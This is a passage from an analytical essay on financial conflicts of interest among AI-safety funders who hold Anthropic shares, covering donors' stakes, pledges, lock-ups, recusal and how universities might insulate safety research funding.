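Longterm Wiki's machine-written page *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the stake at $500 million at the time. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so a stake of that size would have grown to nearly $8 billion before dilution. The couple made the transfer well before the listing and gave up almost all of that gain.

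Transferring the shares to the nonprofit removes the donors' personal profit. But if the nonprofit funds causes they care about, they still have an interest in Anthropic doing well, because those causes then get more money. The grant officers who spend the money have the same interest. The public does not know who votes the shares or whether the nonprofit plans to sell them.

Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, drew a much stronger conclusion in September. He wrote that the shares had gone to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, where they were worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the portfolio. He claimed that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," arguing that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, depended on this money and so could not judge Anthropic independently.

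That last claim goes too far even if he is right about the shares. A foundation that owns stock in a company can still pay for criticism of it, and shared funding does not prove that METR changed a result. But the couple's spokesman still would not name the nonprofit two months later, so METR and other grantees could not easily answer the charge. The donors could name it with little harm to themselves. They could also publish how many Anthropic shares it holds, who votes them, and which grants it has made to organisations that evaluate the company.

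### Keeping the shares and giving money away

Tallinn has kept his Anthropic stake and been open about it. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a page setting out his giving policies and committed him to a minimum amount of giving each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was 20,000 times the lowest price of ether, or $42 million in 2024. That year, his donations funded $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and philanthropic software.

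Tallinn's pledge ran through 2024, but he kept giving afterward. He had made more than $4 million in new grants by the end of March 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Few private donors let readers check their giving year by year, as he does.

A weakness of the formula is that Tallinn tied his minimum to ether, so a rise in Anthropic's shares did not oblige him to give more. His 2024 grants equal less than 0.3% of an $18 billion stake. A private foundation in the United States generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which would be $900 million on a stake that size.

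Judging Tallinn's 2024 giving by a 2026 share price would be unfair. When FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the price valued Anthropic at about $11 billion. If Tallinn then owned 2% of the company, his stake was worth about $220 million and his grants came to nearly a quarter of that. The 5% comparison will be fairer from 2027, when he can probably sell more easily.

Tallinn may also have trouble finding enough good projects. When asked in 2025, he said he had no plan for how to give his money away before powerful AI arrived. He was unsure when it would arrive, and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious to him what to spend it on.

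Tallinn still has a conflict of interest because he keeps his shares, but he is open about them, so readers can allow for it. He also funds people who warn about the labs. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress becomes very dangerous, thanked him publicly and said the project had started in significant part because of him. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* describes him as holding an unusual position between the companies building powerful AI and the organisations calling for more scrutiny of them. His grants to critics are better evidence of independence than a promise would be, but they do not show which applicants he turned down.

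### Selling, disclosing and stepping aside

Governments often expect officials to sell investments that conflict with their role. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, had invested in Anthropic and disclosed it in his public writing before the UK government chose him in June 2023 to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI models. The government announced that he had agreed to steps to manage his conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built such models or made safety tools for them.

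After selling his shares, the official no longer gains from decisions that favour the company, but he may still have friends there and hold the views he held when he invested. Hogarth had also co-founded Plural, an investment firm, and selling personal shares does not remove a partner's interest in the companies his firm owns.

Selling early can be costly. If later funding rounds had diluted FTX's 8% stake by half, it would still have been worth about $39 billion in May 2026, more than 40 times what the estate received. An official who decides public policy should accept that cost. But if a private donor would have spent the gains on safety research, selling early would also have deprived that research of substantial funding.

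Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei had led him to leave OpenAI's board. It was also a conflict of interest at Open Philanthropy, which he still helped lead. In his essays on AI, he disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

Disclosure let readers take the conflict into account when judging Karnofsky's arguments, but it did not settle who should decide on grants. The usual remedy is recusal, where the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision. If Karnofsky stepped aside from a grant to a critic of Anthropic, his colleagues would decide. They would know what their boss's household owned, and until early 2025 they would be spending money from Moskovitz, another Anthropic shareholder. Outsiders can check a recusal only if the funder publishes it, so for each affected grant a funder should publish who stepped aside and who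 decided.

Anthropic later hired Karnofsky to work on safety (Fortune, 2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that by September 2026 Daniela Amodei's holding of about 241 million shares included about 264,500 options and restricted shares belonging to Karnofsky, her husband. At the $83 listing price, his part was worth at most $22 million and hers about $20 billion, so his marriage created a far larger financial conflict than his job did.

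Other grant officers may want to move to a lab as he did, which would give them a reason to favor it beforehand. Disclosing their shares would not reveal this. A funder could require them to wait a year between deciding on grants that affect a lab and working there. This would make grant-making jobs less attractive, particularly in a field where many of the experts already know one another.

Diversification, or spreading wealth across many investments, is a simpler remedy. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its listing, citing the company's own warnings about AI. He oversees pension funds with more than $325 billion, about $7 million of it indirectly invested in Anthropic, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. A 20% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost the funds about $1.4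 million, so he could criticise the company without worrying about its price.

### When the holders can sell

Before a company lists, its early shareholders and staff usually sign lock-up agreements, promising not to sell for several months. This prevents many of them from selling at once and pushing the price down. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders could sell a little in the listing itself, and each sold about 3.38 million shares, or 1.4% of their holding, for $280 million.

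Even after a lock-up ends, US law forbids people to trade on important information that the public does not have. If a worried investor who attends board meetings hears that a new model has failed a safety test, he may be unable to sell until the company publishes the result. The access he wanted as a safeguard can therefore keep him from selling the shares that create his conflict of interest.

US rules let insiders avoid much of this difficulty by scheduling their sales at a time when they have no inside information. Suppose Tallinn arranged to sell a tenth of his original holding every quarter. After a year he would have sold 40%, and a 20% fall from today's price would cost him about $2.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion. After two and a half years he would have sold all of it. Publishing the schedule would also reassure his grantees that he was not waiting for good news about Anthropic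 before selling.

He should easily find buyers. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December 2026, according to Dina, and funds that track the index must buy the shares. Universities and their pension schemes often own such funds, so many will soon have a small stake in Anthropic without having chosen it. These indirect stakes are too small to matter much, but a university with a large direct stake should disclose it.

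### The founders, the staff and the company's fund

Anthropic's founders may soon be able to give far more than its early investors. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In January 2026 Dario Amodei connected the promise to a warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so a founder could back out without breaking a contract.

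The value of the pledges changed quickly around the listing. The table draws on Sataua, Pollard, Quiroz-Gutierrez and InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the founders' wealth.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Seven founders' shares | 80% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, last private round | $58.90 | $99 billion | Nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November, listing price | $83 | $140 billion | $112 billion |
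| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | More than $180 billion | About $150 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | Just over $160 billion | About $130 billion |
| 20 November, afternoon | $85 | $142 billion | About $114 billion |

Between the first trade and the following afternoon, the pledges lost about $36 billion in value, roughly 700 times Tallinn's grants for 2024. A charity that had based its budget on the opening price would have had to cut it by a quarter the next day.

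Anthropic's founders can reduce their financial interest in the company by giving away shares without reducing their power over it. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Lichtenberg reports that he cannot take these shares back but still votes them under an agreement with the funds. They were worth about $380 million at the listing price, a little over 2% of what his pledge would require. The founders would also keep their majority in the general vote even if they gave away all their ordinary shares.

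Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time of the listing, and many intend to donate. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, buyers had struggled to find employees willing to sell shares, because many expected the company to become even more valuable. Such employees may delay their donations for the same reason. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because some employees care more about global health or animal welfare.

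Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares (846.8 million), worth about $70 billion at the listing price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund will consider large gifts to established nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, and Anthropic has said that some of the money may help with AI's effects on jobs. University safety research could qualify for a gift, but the stated plans do not set aside any money for it.

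### When one share price supports many grants

Suppose a university centre spends £1 million a year and gets £250,000 from each of four funders: Coefficient Giving, Tallinn, a group of Anthropic employees, and a government research council. Its funding is less diversified than it looks if the first three keep most of their wealth in Anthropic. If they halve their grants when Anthropic's shares halve in value, the centre loses £375,000, compared with £125,000 if only one of them owned the shares.

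The centre might face this cut just when its work was most needed. Mission hedging helps donors if Anthropic's shares rise as AI becomes more dangerous. But the shares could also collapse if a less careful rival overtook Anthropic. AI would then be at least as dangerous, and donors would have less money to spend on making it safe.

Even before any crash, dependence could also affect what researchers say. Some effective altruists worry that their movement will go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more severely, or favour policies that suit Anthropic, because so many of its donors hold shares in the company. A researcher who reported a serious fault in Claude would risk their own grant and the future income of colleagues across the field. Money from the OpenAI Foundation would only partly balance this. The foundation and Anthropic's shareholders have different interests when researchers compare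 the two labs, but both would lose money if governments stopped the training of new models.

The best argument for accepting the money is that it would otherwise go to people with no interest in safety. Iconiq, a commercial investment firm, has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $26 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and owes its clients the profits. If a firm like that had bought Tallinn's shares in 2021, safety researchers would have got none of the gains. The shares would still exist if universities refused his money now.

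That argument supports taking the money, but a university can do so without staying exposed to the share price. If a donor gives shares, the university can sell them as soon as it receives them and put the proceeds into an endowment. At the listing price, half of one percent of the founders' pledges would be worth $560 million. Drawing 4% a year would provide about $22 million, nearly 40 times what Tallinn's fund recommended directly to universities in 2025, and a later fall in Anthropic's share price would not reduce that income.

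Money already given should also be less likely to be reclaimed than FTX's grants were. According to Transformer, a commentator named Kaufman thinks nobody would demand the return of donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A crash would still stop new gifts.

Work that could directly damage Anthropic, such as tests of Claude or research on laws to halt training, needs at least one funder with no large stake in any lab. A government research council or a charity like the Leverhulme Trust could pay for it. Such funders have much less to give than Anthropic's shareholders, so a university should save these funders' money for the research those shareholders have the most reason to dislike.
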